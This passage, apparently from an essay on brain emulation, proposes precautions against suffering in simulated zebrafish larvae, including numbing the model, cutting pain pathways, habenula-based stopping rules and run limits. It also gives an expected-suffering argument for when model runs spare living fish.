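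This would not cover every kind of suffering. In one task, for example, a fish swims in vain until it gives up, and a modeller could limit this to seconds rather than hours. There is also no good reason to do to a fish what Wormuth did to his fly. In a zebrafish, that might mean stimulating the habenula every time the player lost a life.

A researcher who studies injury can't leave it out of the model, but could numb the model by imitating lidocaine. This would mean multiplying the output of the injury-detecting cells by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 is a complete block. Morphine would be harder to imitate until biologists map the larva's opioid receptors.

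A complete block would make it impossible to check the model's tail flick against a real larva's. For that test, the modeller could keep the connections from the injury-detecting cells to the hindbrain and spinal cord and cut those that lead on to the habenula, hypothalamus and pallium. This would protect the emulated larva if pain becomes unpleasant in the forebrain. If Merker is right about the midbrain, the modeller would also have to cut the connections to the tectum and neighbouring regions. That would leave little more than a hindbrain and spinal cord, which is enough to test a reflex.

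Stopping rules would catch problems that the other precautions miss. A laboratory could measure the mean and standard deviation of the habenula's activity in undisturbed living larvae, and halt the model whenever its simulated habenula stayed more than three standard deviations above that mean for ten seconds. The ten seconds should be measured in simulated time, since a fast computer might simulate an hour of a larva's life in minutes. Mild warmth and a harmless tap also activate the habenula, so the rule would sometimes stop a run unnecessarily. These false alarms would cause little disruption, because the program can save its state and resume once somebody has checked it.

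A stopping rule is only as reliable as the simulated habenula, which may be one of the worst-copied parts of the first models. A limit on the number and length of injury runs, agreed in advance, doesn't depend on the habenula. Laboratories could also store and share the output of each run to avoid repeating it. A program with no random element gives the same result every time it starts from the same state, so repeating an injury run would add no information.

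Stopping an emulated larva is easier than stopping an experiment on a living one, because a program can stop between one time step and the next. The anaesthetic usually used to kill larvae takes about a minute to act, and Burkhardt and colleagues report that fish show aversive reactions to it.

The people who release the data are in the best position to ask for these precautions. Janelia already makes researchers fill in a form for early access to the fish map and asks them not to pass the data on. It could add a condition on simulated injury. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for stating how faithful an emulation is, which could also cover whether the model has working injury pathways and what its makers feed into them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a norm could spread through the field quickly, though it would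 not bind hobbyists once a model was public.

### What models could spare living fish

Researchers use more than five million zebrafish a year worldwide, according to Burkhardt and colleagues. A model that replaced even 1% of them would spare more than 50,000 a year.

A living fish in an experiment carries a risk of p × s, since nothing has to transfer to a model. One run of a faithful model of the same experiment carries a risk of p × t × s. Replacing one fish with n runs therefore reduces expected suffering as long as n is less than 1/t. This limit doesn't depend on p or s, so people who disagree about how likely fish are to feel pain can still agree on it.

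The limit is 50 runs for each fish spared if t is 0.02, and two if t is 0.5. Numbing the model so that each run is a tenth as bad would raise both limits tenfold.

Laboratories could easily exceed those limits. A company that tested 10,000 treatments on simulated injured larvae, instead of experimenting on 100 living ones, would make 100 runs for each living fish it replaced. At a t of 0.02, that would double the expected suffering. Laboratories would be most tempted to run more simulations where models are most useful, because each run costs almost nothing.

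A brain model could replace only some of the five million fish. It can't replace those that biologists use to study hearts or tumours, or to test whether a chemical is poisonous. It could replace some experiments on behaviour and brain activity, but only after enough experiments on living larvae to show that it was accurate. A laboratory that claims to be sparing animals should count those larvae, and its runs of the model, against the number it spares.
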